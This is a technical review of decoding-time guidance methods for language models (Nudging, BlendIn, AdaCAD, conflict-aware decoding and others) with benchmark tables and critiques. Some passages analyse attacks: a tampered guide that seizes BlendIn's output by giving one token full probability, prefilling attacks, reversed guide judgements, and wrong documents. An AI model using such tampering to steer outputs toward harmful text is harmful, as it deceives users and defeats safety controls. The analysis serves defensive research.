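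| Base model's prediction | Top probability | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite: 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Two rivals: 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| One leader at 0.35, 65 others at 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.36 |

A rule that intervenes when the top probability is below 0.4 would not intervene in the case with two rival tokens, and neither would a rule that requires an entropy above 1. A rule based on the gap between the top two probabilities would rank that case as the most uncertain.

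None of these measures shows why the model is unsure. It may not know the answer, or several wordings may be equally good.

### Nudging

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, steer a large untuned model with a small tuned one:

1. The base model writes until its top probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The guide supplies the next word.
3. The base model continues from the longer text until it is unsure again.

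This can be seen as a linear mixture whose weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Because the guide supplies a whole word instead of a token, the two models can have different vocabularies.

To justify the threshold, Fei and colleagues compared untuned models with their tuned versions, token by token. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, that token differed from the tuned version's choice more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, but they included more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice ranked below third in the untuned model's prediction.

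Most of the inserted words set the format or direction of the answer. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. On its own, Llama-2-70B immediately answered that 21 had missed out. When a small guide added words such as "Sure" and "So, let's", the model worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 17.

These are average scores on 11 benchmarks:

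| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Large model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The guide supplied only about 10% of the tokens in most cases, and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 all worked well. On a smaller set of questions, Nudging beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points. With Llama-2, Nudging cost about 15% more than running the base model alone.

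The gains look larger than they are because the untuned models started so low. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems alone and 74.6% with Nudging. A 2-billion-parameter guide can hardly have added that much arithmetic ability, so the base model alone was probably failing to answer in the expected way. This explanation fits the finding that a larger base model helped a lot and a larger guide helped little.

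A weak guide can also make the base model perform worse. On a test of reasoning about dates, the OLMo base model scored 15.2% alone and its guide scored 4.3%, but together they scored 6.0%.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that Nudging assumes a well-calibrated base model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often it is right. They also warn that someone could use a guide trained to produce harmful text. Nudging has no defence against this, because the guide alone determines each word it supplies.

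### A weight that follows the gap

The looped-transformer paper changes the weight smoothly instead of switching it on and off:

w = maximum weight × (1 − gap between the top two probabilities)

When the maximum weight is 1, the invented predictions in the table get weights of 0.08 for the favourite, 0.95 for the two rivals and 0.66 for the leader with 65 others. The program uses this weight in the contrastive formula, with the model's first pass as the weak prediction.

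On competition mathematics, the adaptive rule did slightly better than a fixed weight in most comparisons. These are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt by the versions of Ouro trained to reason at length:

| Model and test | No guidance | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, AIME 2024 | 50.8 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B, AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 47.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B, OlympiadBench | 61.3 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
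| Ouro-2.6B, AIME 2024 | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B, AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| Ouro-2.6B, OlympiadBench | 64.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

The differences between the two kinds of weight are small on the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. On multiple-choice tests, the adaptive rule had the higher average in six of seven configurations, by at most half a point.

The adaptive rule's clearer advantage is stability. Accuracy stayed above the unguided level with maximum weights from 0.5 to 1.0, where fixed weights overshoot. But the typical weight can be far below the maximum. Suppose the gap is 0.95 at nine tokens out of ten and 0.1 at the tenth. With a maximum of 1, the average weight is 0.135, below the 0.2 to 0.3 that works best as a fixed weight for writing. Some of the stability may therefore come from applying less guidance overall. Comparing the adaptive and fixed rules at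 the same average weight would settle this.

The rule also can't prevent overshooting on close decisions, since a near-tie gets almost the maximum weight. Ouro-1.4B gained less on its least certain questions at a fixed weight of 1 than at 0.5, and an adaptive rule with a maximum of 1 applies about the same weight to those questions as the fixed weight of 1. The safe maximum also varies between models. For writing, the paper chose 1.0 for Ouro-2.6B but 0.25 for Huginn.

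Looped-Qwen3's one-attempt success rate on AIME 2024 fell with a fixed weight and was slightly lower still with the adaptive weight, at 61.0%. The guide in all these tests is an earlier pass of the same model, so they don't show what happens when the guide is biased or tampered with.

### When the guide steps in too often

Gan and colleagues tested nudging on nine models and six benchmarks. They paired small tuned guides with larger untuned base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, both within and across families. Llama and Gemma guides worked about as well across families as within them, but Qwen3-1.7B made the larger Qwen model worse on all six benchmarks. The researchers first suspected mismatched vocabularies, but how often the guide's token appeared among the base model's likely candidates did not predict the results.

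The share of tokens that the guide supplied was a better warning sign, with trouble usually starting above about 20%. A high share correlated with a low score at a statistically significant level on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (a test of factual accuracy) and the safety test XSTest, but with only nine pairings, one bad guide could account for much of the correlation. The full GSM8K test set allows a cleaner comparison because the base model and questions stay the same. When Llama guided Gemma-2-9B, it supplied 10.0% of the tokens and the pair solved 59% of the problems, whereas Qwen supplied 23.5% and the pair solved 50%. The base model had low confidence more than twice as often when continuing from Qwen's words as from Llama's, which supports the idea that bad suggestions lead to more interventions.

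The intervention rate is a useful warning because a developer can measure it on about 100 prompts without knowing the correct answers. But a high rate can be a false alarm. Llama supplied 22.9% of Gemma's tokens on the full XSTest set, and the pair still scored 0.90. Qwen's frequent interventions raised Gemma's score on a 100-question GSM8K sample from 0.32 to 0.54.

Capping the rate at 15% does not help either. On GSM8K, the cap lowered the score of every pairing that Gan and colleagues tested:

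| Guide and base model | Nudging | With a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen guiding Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gemma guiding Llama | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The cap hurt even the pairing of Llama guiding Gemma, where the average rate was already below 15%. This is likely because uncertain tokens cluster at the start of an answer, so the running share passes 15% early and the base model gets no guidance after that.

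### BlendIn's weight

BlendIn, Gan and colleagues' own method, keeps Nudging's trigger but mixes the two predictions instead of handing the choice to the guide. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, the weight is

w = guide's top probability / (base model's top probability + guide's top probability) + bonus

The bonus is 0.1 times the probability that the base model gives the guide's most probable token. Gan and colleagues describe the bonus as at most 0.1, but it is always below 0.04 because the formula applies only when every token has a base probability below 0.4. The program keeps w between 0 and 1, forms the linear mixture and takes its most probable token.

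Let b be the base model's top probability and g the guide's. Without the bonus, the base model contributes b² / (b + g) to its top token and the guide contributes g² / (b + g) to its own. If the two models have no plausible tokens in common, the more confident model's top token ranks first, and the mixture works like a hard choice between the models.

Mixing can favor a token that neither model ranks first if both assign it some probability. Suppose the base model gives "quick" 0.30 and "short" 0.28, while the guide gives "brief" 0.35 and "short" 0.33. The guide's weight is about 0.54, and the mixture gives "short" 31%, "brief" 19% and "quick" 14%, whereas Nudging would have chosen "brief".

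Gan and colleagues also tried a hard filter that accepted the guide's token only if it was among the base model's top candidates and the guide was more confident than the base model. On GSM8K, the filter lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.45 for one Llama pair and from 0.66 to 0.41 for a Gemma pair, so it rejected many useful suggestions.

### Conflicting results for BlendIn

On samples of 100 questions, BlendIn's largest relative gain over Nudging was 50%, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, or five questions. A reported gain of 33% was a rise from 0.03 to 0.04, or one question. On the full test sets, the two methods' scores were the same to two decimal places in six of the nine comparisons. In the other three, BlendIn scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher, well within the margins of error.

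The headline gain of 50% comes from XSTest, where Nudging's scores are inconsistent. With Qwen guiding Llama, Nudging scored 0.03 on the sample of 100 questions and 0.52 on the full set. A random sample of that size would almost never differ so much by chance, so the scoring or the questions must have differed in some other way.

The results for Qwen guiding Llama also conflict with each other. Gan and colleagues report BlendIn's scores with default settings on the full test sets twice, once in their main full-test results and once in a table that tests how sensitive the method is to its settings:

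| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| BlendIn, full-test results | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| BlendIn, sensitivity table | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Mixture with w fixed at 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mixture with w fixed at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Mixture with w fixed at 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The margin of error on GSM8K is about 0.024, so chance cannot explain the difference between the guided model's scores of 0.29 in one table and 0.12 in the other. The base model alone scored 0.11 on the 100-question sample, so the first score would be a large improvement and the second almost none.

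If the sensitivity table is right, BlendIn is much worse than Nudging on two benchmarks, and a fixed weight of 0.5 beats its adaptive weight on both. If the full-test results are right, the adaptive weight roughly equals the best fixed weight on each benchmark. This would still be useful, because the best fixed weight differs between benchmarks and users would not need to search for it. Until someone repeats the experiment, there is no good evidence that BlendIn improves on Nudging. The conflict does not affect the findings about intervention rates and capping, which come from runs of Nudging.

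### A confident guide that is wrong

The formula for BlendIn's weight contains no information about whether the guide is right. Suppose a problem calls for subtraction, and the base model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.30 and the plus sign 0.25. If the guide gives its favourite sign 0.90, the weight before the bonus is 0.90 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 0.75, whichever sign it favours. With the bonus, the results are:

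| Guide's prediction | Weight w | Minus sign | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right: minus 0.90, plus 0.05 | 0.780 | 77% | 9% |
| Sure and wrong: minus 0.05, plus 0.90 | 0.775 | 11% | 75% |
| Unsure and wrong: minus 0.12, plus 0.15 | 0.358 | 24% | 21% |

The guide determines the token when its confidence is high, but when its confidence is low, its weight drops and the base model's correct choice is kept. The bonus for agreement depends little on whether the guide is right, adding 0.030 to the weight when it is right and 0.025 when it is wrong.

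Someone who has tampered with the guide can exploit this by giving one token a probability of 1. The base model's top probability is below 0.4 whenever the rule applies, so the weight is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The tampered token therefore gets more than 71% of the mixture and is always the most probable. Against such a guide, BlendIn protects no better than Nudging. The guide can still move at most w of the probability, as in any linear mixture, but w is too high for that limit to help.

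Low confidence in the base model suggests that several continuations are still plausible, and high confidence in the guide means that it strongly favors one. If the guide is well calibrated for the task, the continuation it favors is usually a good one, so weighting by confidence makes sense. But a guide that has learned a bias or the wrong target can be confident in its mistakes. These mistakes might not show up as a high intervention rate, because fluent but harmful words could lead the base model into text that it continues with confidence.

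Relying on the base model's confidence can leave errors uncorrected even when the guide is perfect. If the base model assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer, Nudging and BlendIn don't use the guide at all, and the gap-based rule gives the guide almost no weight.

### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Several 2026 methods apply the same idea to other kinds of guide. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses contrastive guidance only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. It gets the weak prediction from the same model by replacing some recent high-confidence tokens with placeholders.

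*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reward guidance only when the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold. The guide is a model that predicts the final reward from a partial text. When guidance applies, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(w × predicted reward).

One experiment compared several ways of choosing where to intervene, using two small models and 100 prompts from each of a safety test and a helpfulness test. Choosing tokens by entropy worked best at nearly every intervention rate. Steering random tokens did worse, so the benefit does not come only from steering less. Steering the first tokens of each answer was competitive on the safety test at low rates but soon stopped improving as the rate rose.

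In the main experiments, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. Steering about 20% generally matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. Raising the weight could make the output much worse when the program steered every token, but steering fewer tokens allowed higher weights. The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks. At that threshold, harmful prompts triggered more steering than ordinary ones because the base models were less sure how to answer them.

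Nudging replaces the base model's choice, while Hu and colleagues only adjust the probabilities of its likely candidates, so the two rates are not comparable. A rate of 80% would be alarming in Nudging, but the 20% warning level applies only to methods that replace the base model's choice.

Most of these scores come from a Skywork reward model, and another model in the same series supplied the guide's training scores. The two may share mistakes, although Hu and colleagues call the evaluator independent. A check with GPT-4o on some of the settings gave the same ranking of methods. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that an uncertain token is not always important, and that a token chosen with confidence can have large effects later.

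### Choosing a word from the reward model's gradient

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also wait for high entropy but then insert a single token. The program chooses it using the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if a different token stood at that position. It inserts the token with the highest estimated reward, and the base model continues until entropy is high again. The program repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

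They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety test used prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues:

| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Best of 64 answers | 34.3% | 52.5% |
| Gradient-guided insertion | 26.2% | 54.0% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the attack rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

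The inserted tokens account for only part of these gains. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and kept the sampled stretch of text with the highest reward, 38.0% of attacks succeeded and accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 52.9%. This selection produced nearly nine of the ten points gained on MMLU-Pro, while the gradient contributed much more on the safety test.

The attack rate also depends on the entropy threshold. On 100 harmful prompts, a threshold of 1.5 led to insertions at 9.7% of tokens and a 26% attack rate. Raising it to 2.0 reduced insertions to 6.3%, but the attack rate rose to 38%. Lowering it to 0.5 increased insertions to 16.2% and prevented only one more attack than 1.5 did. Replacing entropy with Nudging's trigger, the top probability, raised the attack rate from 26% to 32% and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 54.0% to 52.4%. That comparison would be more convincing if both triggers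 fired equally often.

Lin and Zhang also looked for over-optimization on MMLU-Pro and found it in best-of-n. The accuracy of their own method rose steadily as they increased the number of attempts per stretch from one to eight. This is encouraging, though accuracy might still start to fall with more attempts.

The prefilling attacks also show why a tampered guide may need to control only a few tokens. The attacker wrote only the opening of each answer, yet the unguided model completed more than half of the harmful requests. A tampered guide could have a similar effect by choosing the first word when the base model is uncertain, even if the base model is confident about everything after it.

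### Waiting until the guide is sure

The base model's uncertainty is a reason to use the guide, but the guide may be just as uncertain. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the guide's confidence to decide when to rely on it. The guide is a tiny network with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token the base model proposes. The original method lets it judge every token, but Zhu, Li and colleagues found that it was close to 50/50 on most of them.

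The program measures the guide's confidence as ln 2, the maximum entropy for two options, minus the guide's entropy. A guide that is 90% sure scores 0.37, and one that is 55% sure scores 0.005. The program multiplies this score by a measure of how rare the proposed word is, so common words such as "the" get low scores. It consults the guide only if the product exceeds a set multiple of its average over recent tokens. If the guide rejects the token, the program moves on to the base model's next candidate.

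This skipped about half of the interventions. Zhu and colleagues compared answers in pairs and subtracted the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins. On two general benchmarks, their method had an average lead of about 5 points over the version that guides every token. On three safety benchmarks, it had a lead of 6 to 12 points over a version that guided the same share of tokens, chosen at random.

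In a test across six settings, using the guide's confidence alone improved on guiding every token by only 0 to 4.5 points. Adding word rarity increased the lead to between 4.5 and 11 points. Because the threshold is relative, a guide with low confidence throughout can still influence the text where its confidence is slightly higher than usual.

The headline figure of 15.6 points combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and the safety results alone are less favourable. That figure comes from Mistral-7B-v0.1, where the selective method led by 36.2 points on helpfulness but trailed by 5.5 on harmlessness. In eight of nine comparisons, covering three Mistral models and three safety benchmarks, its answers were less harmless than those produced by guiding every token. The two Llama models mostly improved on both measures. Skipping a guide's less certain judgements can evidently discard useful warnings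 as well as noise.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the guide's ability still limits the result, that its biases may become stronger, and that an attacker could reverse its judgements. Reversing them would leave the guide's confidence unchanged, since 90% confidence in "reject" would become 90% confidence in "accept".

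## Adaptive weights based on disagreement

Other adaptive weights depend on how much two predictions disagree, rather than on how confident either one is. Researchers developed them mainly for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The same model makes both predictions, one with the documents and one without them.

### Context-aware decoding

Many question-answering systems search for a relevant document and add it to the prompt, because the model's training data may be out of date or lack the answer. However, the model does not always use the document. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave a LLaMA model a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many World Cups the country had won, the model answered "Two".

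Their remedy, context-aware decoding, uses the classifier-free guidance formula, with the document taking the place of the prompt. The weight w sets how much the method amplifies the difference the document makes to each logit. At w = 0, the model answers with the document in its prompt and no amplification, which is plain reading. Shi and colleagues used w = 0.5 for summaries and w = 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. On one such set of questions, LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6% with plain reading.

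Shi and colleagues intended the method for reliable documents. A wrong document acts as a misaligned guide, because the difference then points towards the wrong answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, and the document wrongly gives Lyon. With invented numbers for a two-word vocabulary, the predictions are:

| Prediction | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 90% | 10% |
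| With the document | 40% | 60% |
| Context-aware decoding, w = 1 | 5% | 95% |

### Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the weight

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute it, the program averages the two distributions, calculates the KL divergence from each one to the average, and takes the mean of the results. In the example, the average is 65% "Paris" and 35% "Lyon". The KL divergences are 0.129 with the document and 0.168 without it, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.148 nats.

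The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when they have no tokens in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric, so swapping the two distributions does not change it.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used this number as w in *AdaCAD*, recomputing it at every token. They reasoned that a large divergence shows a conflict between the document and the model's training, so the document needs more weight. When the two agree, amplification can only do damage. In the example, AdaCAD's weight of 0.148 raises "Lyon" from 60% to 69%, a much smaller increase than at w = 1. For summaries, where the divergence tends to be low over the first few tokens, they set a minimum weight of 0.3.

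### AdaCAD's results in 2024

When the document agreed with the model's own answer, AdaCAD's adaptive weight avoided most of the accuracy loss that a fixed weight caused. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing documents to match the answers that Llama3-70B gave without them. Accuracy on these questions was 88.2% with ordinary decoding, 64.0% with a fixed weight of 1 and 86.4% with AdaCAD. On questions with conflicting documents, accuracy was 51.6%, 79.6% and 62.8%, respectively. AdaCAD's highest weight in each answer averaged 0.28 without conflict and 0.45 with it.

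Across four models and six sets of questions, AdaCAD averaged 14.2 points higher than the fixed weight and 2.4 points higher than plain reading. Nearly all of the gain over plain reading came from one set, NQ-SWAP, where AdaCAD gained about 13 points, compared with an average of 0.2 on the other five. The makers of NQ-SWAP replaced the true answer in each document with a false one and counted the false one as correct. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, but the altered document gives 10, so "10" counts as correct.

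A method should follow the document when the document is newer than the model, but NQ-SWAP's documents contain deliberately altered answers, so a method scores higher there by repeating errors. The models tested also had not been tuned to follow instructions. On instruction-tuned versions, Wang and colleagues measured an average gain of only 0.7 points over ordinary decoding with the document in the prompt.

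### Why a fixed rule scores along a straight line

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no rule chosen in advance can suit every collection of documents. They give a system one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer, and give zero when it declines to answer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any fixed rule has one average score on right documents and another on wrong documents.
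2. If a share f of the documents is right, the rule's overall score is f × (score on right documents) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong documents). Plotted against f, this is a straight line.
3. Someone who knows f can pick whichever rule scores best at that value. The best achievable score at each f is therefore the height of the highest line there.
4. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so it forms a convex curve. The curve lies on or above every line, and a fixed rule falls below it wherever some other rule does better.

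Three methods that Pham and Tran tested with Llama-3.1-8B show the effect. Astute RAG draws first on what the model learned in training. The scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the last three columns follow from the formula in step 2:

| Method | Right documents | Wrong documents | f = 10% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 | −5.9 | 6.3 | 18.5 |
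| Plain reading | 55.7 | −19.1 | −11.6 | 18.3 | 48.2 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | −48.7 | 2.7 | 54.0 |

Each of the three methods performs best at one of these values of f. AdaCAD beats plain reading only when more than about 79% of the documents are right.

The argument assumes that collections differ only in the share of right documents, not, for instance, in how convincing the wrong ones are. It also gives no minimum for the gap between a fixed rule and the curve. If some signal revealed perfectly which source was right, one fixed rule would be best at every f. In practice, the gap therefore depends on how much a signal such as the divergence reveals about which source is right.

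### Disagreement has no direction

In the reverse of the Paris example, the model gives "Lyon" 60% and "Paris" 40% without a document, and a correct document raises "Paris" to 90%. The predictions with and without the document are swapped, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is again 0.148, and AdaCAD amplifies the correct document exactly as much as it amplified the wrong one.

Pham and Tran put this in terms of Bayes' rule. When the document and the model conflict, the odds that the document is the one that is right are

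prior odds × (chance of this divergence if the document is right / chance of this divergence if the model is right)

If the divergence has the same distribution in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Under that condition, Pham and Tran prove that no rule based on the divergence can beat the best rule that ignores it. They also prove that following the document more closely as the divergence rises cannot help if, in conflicts between the document and the model, the document is right less than half the time and no more often than the model.

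Symmetry alone does not guarantee the condition. Wrong documents might produce larger divergences than right ones, and a large divergence would then be a reason to suspect the document. Only an experiment can show whether the condition holds for a real model.

### The GRACE experiments

The GRACE benchmark pairs each question with four contexts, each a set of facts from the Wikidata database. One has the right facts, one lacks the necessary fact, one replaces it with a wrong fact, and one includes both the right and the wrong fact. The model's answer without any context is the same in all four cases, so any difference in score comes from the context. Pham and Tran ran AdaCAD on Llama-3.1-8B with 675 questions.

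At the first token, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.284 with right contexts and 0.335 with wrong ones. The divergence that sets the weight is therefore a weak sign that the context is wrong, but AdaCAD steers the output more strongly towards the context when the divergence is higher.

When the context was wrong, the weight was almost the same whether or not the model could answer correctly on its own. Among outputs that began directly with an answer, it averaged 0.375 when the model could and 0.367 when it could not, with a margin of error of about 0.03. Over all outputs, the averages were 0.345 and 0.343, and the divergence for a larger Qwen model was 0.169 in both cases. These results support the condition in the proof but don't fully establish it, because the comparison leaves out correct contexts that contradict the model's wrong answer.

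In 267 cases, the model knew the answer and the context was wrong:

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| Fixed weight, w = 1 | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |

With amplification, the model gave wrong answers in many cases where it had previously declined to answer, and it did not give more right answers. But when the context was correct, AdaCAD scored 66.8, compared with 55.7 for plain reading, and this was the best result of any method with this model.

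The weight may not have caused the whole increase in wrong answers, because the prompts differed. The plain-reading prompt included instructions to weigh both sources and to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither supported an answer. The other two methods used AdaCAD's original prompt, which limits the answer to the references and does not mention declining. Running that prompt at w = 0 would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weight. The fixed weight of 1 produced fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD, whose weight cannot exceed 0.693, so the harm does not simply grow with w.

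Pham and Tran also sorted the wrong contexts by AdaCAD's weight at the first token. AdaCAD scored −38.2 on the third of these contexts with the lowest weights and −79.1 on the third with the highest, while plain reading showed no clear trend. The pattern disappeared when they sorted by the average weight over all tokens.

AdaCAD behaved similarly on ClashEval, a benchmark of 10,942 question-and-document pairs in which 89% of the documents contain an altered answer. It scored higher than plain reading with original documents (78.9 compared with 75.3) and lower with altered ones (−67.0 compared with −55.0).

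### Stating how often documents are right

Pham and Tran's remedy gathers separate evidence about each source and asks the user for a prior, meaning an estimate of how often documents are right. It chooses among finished answers instead of weighting tokens:

1. The model sees the question and the context and writes short notes of what it already knows about them. It does this six times, because a fact that recurs is more likely to be true.
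2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true.
3. The model reads the context and the notes, then gives the context's answer, its own answer and a conclusion separately.
4. A second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.
5. The program adjusts the odds of answers taken from the context to match the user's prior. It returns the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and declines otherwise.

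Pham and Tran trained the selector on data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, or odds of 1 to 3. A user who expects half to be right has prior odds of 1 to 1, so the program triples the odds of the context's answer. If the selector gave that answer a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5, the odds become 4.5 and the probability 82%. If the user expects only 10% to be right, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the probability to 33%, so the program would not return the context's answer.

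On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. In the 267 cases where the model's own knowledge was more reliable than the context, it answered 32.2% correctly and 16.5% incorrectly.

Pham and Tran then varied the share of right contexts and set the prior to match it. With Qwen, the adaptive method beat the best fixed method by 25.7 points when 10% of contexts were right, 21.3 at 50% and a statistically insignificant 1.5 at 99%. With Llama, the leads at the same shares were 10.7, 4.4 and 0.7 points.

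Most of the benefit came from the notes. Without them, the system scored 23.6 with Qwen and 20.6 with Llama, while plain reading scored 22.6 and 27.5. The exact prior mattered less on GRACE's standard mix of contexts, where any value from 10% to 50% gave a similar overall score. The system takes five to six seconds per question, compared with under 0.3 seconds for plain reading.

The gains disappear when the model has little useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time without documents. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for plain reading, and increasing the prior to 99% raised its score only to 8.8. It also tied with the best alternative on a set of unusual question types where the contexts were right but the model had little relevant knowledge.

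On ClashEval with Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 21 points better than AdaCAD but far below GenRead's −9.5. GenRead ignores the document, and it declined to answer 62% of the questions. The selector had learned from database facts, and on these prose documents it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting the prior to the true share of correct documents barely reduced the error.

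Repetition can also be misleading. In all six runs on one question, the model wrongly named John Maynard Smith as the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins, which made the false note look reliable. The user must also supply a prior, and Pham and Tran leave estimating it from unlabelled questions to future work. Checking a sample of documents by hand would give an estimate, much like calibrating a fixed weight on known answers. An attacker who later added documents could make that estimate wrong.

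### Combining disagreement with confidence

Other methods keep a weight at each token but add signals that have a direction. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines a Rényi divergence of order 0.5 with two measures of confidence: how much the document lowers the model's entropy, and how far the top token leads the second when the model has the document. The divergence equals −2 times the logarithm of the sum of √(p × q) over all tokens, where p and q are a token's probabilities with and without the document. Swapping p and q doesn't change the divergence, so any information about direction has to come from the confidence measures.

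With Llama3-70B, CoCoA averaged 77.9% on the six question sets from the AdaCAD experiments, compared with 68.7% for AdaCAD. The documents supported the expected answers, including the false answers in NQ-SWAP, so these tests could not reveal harm from wrong documents.

According to the paper's text, greater conflict moves the prediction towards the document, but the printed formula moves it away.

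Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, treat CoCoA as adding a constant to the weight, so that it extrapolates past the prediction made with the document. In their tests with Llama3-8B, CoCoA averaged 23.5%, below AdaCAD's 32.1% and plain reading's 35.4%. Khandelwal and colleagues had found CoCoA nine points ahead of AdaCAD with the same model. These conflicting results leave CoCoA's advantage in doubt, though a difference in the formula could explain them.

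Jiang and colleagues' own method, conflict-aware decoding, sets the size of the weight to the Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by ln 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The sign is positive if the model's top probability is higher with the document than without it, and negative otherwise. A negative weight moves the prediction back towards the answer the model would give without the document, and at w = −1 the document has no effect.

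In the Paris example, the wrong document lowers the top probability from 90% to 60%, so w is −0.21 and "Paris" becomes the most likely answer again, at 54%. In the reverse case, the correct document raises the top probability from 60% to 90%, so w is +0.21 and "Paris" rises to 94%. The rule favors the correct answer in both cases, but it would amplify the influence of a wrong document that made the model more confident.

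They tested this with a benchmark that first checks what each model can answer without documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 400 questions of each kind:

| Model | Wrong document, model right: plain | AdaCAD | Conflict-aware | Right document, model wrong: plain | Conflict-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
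| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 84.3 |

Much of the gain came from the new rule for choosing the weight's sign. On the whole benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with AdaCAD, 59.9% with the new sign rule and a constant size of 0.5, and 63.3% when the divergence was used as the size instead. Jiang and colleagues also compared signals for choosing the sign. Checking whether the two top tokens differed was barely better than chance. Comparing confidence worked better than a threshold on the divergence, which fits Pham and Tran's argument.

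Even so, the method failed on at least two thirds of the wrong documents. The benchmark probably overstates its performance, because it includes only facts that the model got right when asked in three different wordings, and a model is likely to be confident about those. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with correct documents, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 60.4% with plain reading to 48.4% with the method. The rule also does not adjust for how often documents are correct, so its score varies linearly with the share of correct documents.

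### Less weight at extreme disagreement

AdaCAD's weight is highest when the two predictions do not overlap at all. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, Yang and Chang, 2026) lowers the weight again at that extreme. Its system transcribes speech from sound and video, and the weak prediction in the contrastive formula comes from the same model using sound alone.

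They multiply a base weight of 0.3 by a bell-shaped factor:

factor = exp(−(d − 0.35)² / 0.045)

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by ln 2. The factor is 1 at d = 0.35, about 0.07 when the predictions are identical, 0.14 at d = 0.65 and almost zero at d = 1. Two other factors depend on how much of the model's attention goes to the sound and how widely the model spreads that attention.

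The weight is reduced because heavy noise can make the sound-only prediction collapse, leaving many tokens with almost no probability. The subtraction then boosts absurd tokens, which is the same failure that the plausibility constraint prevents in contrastive decoding.

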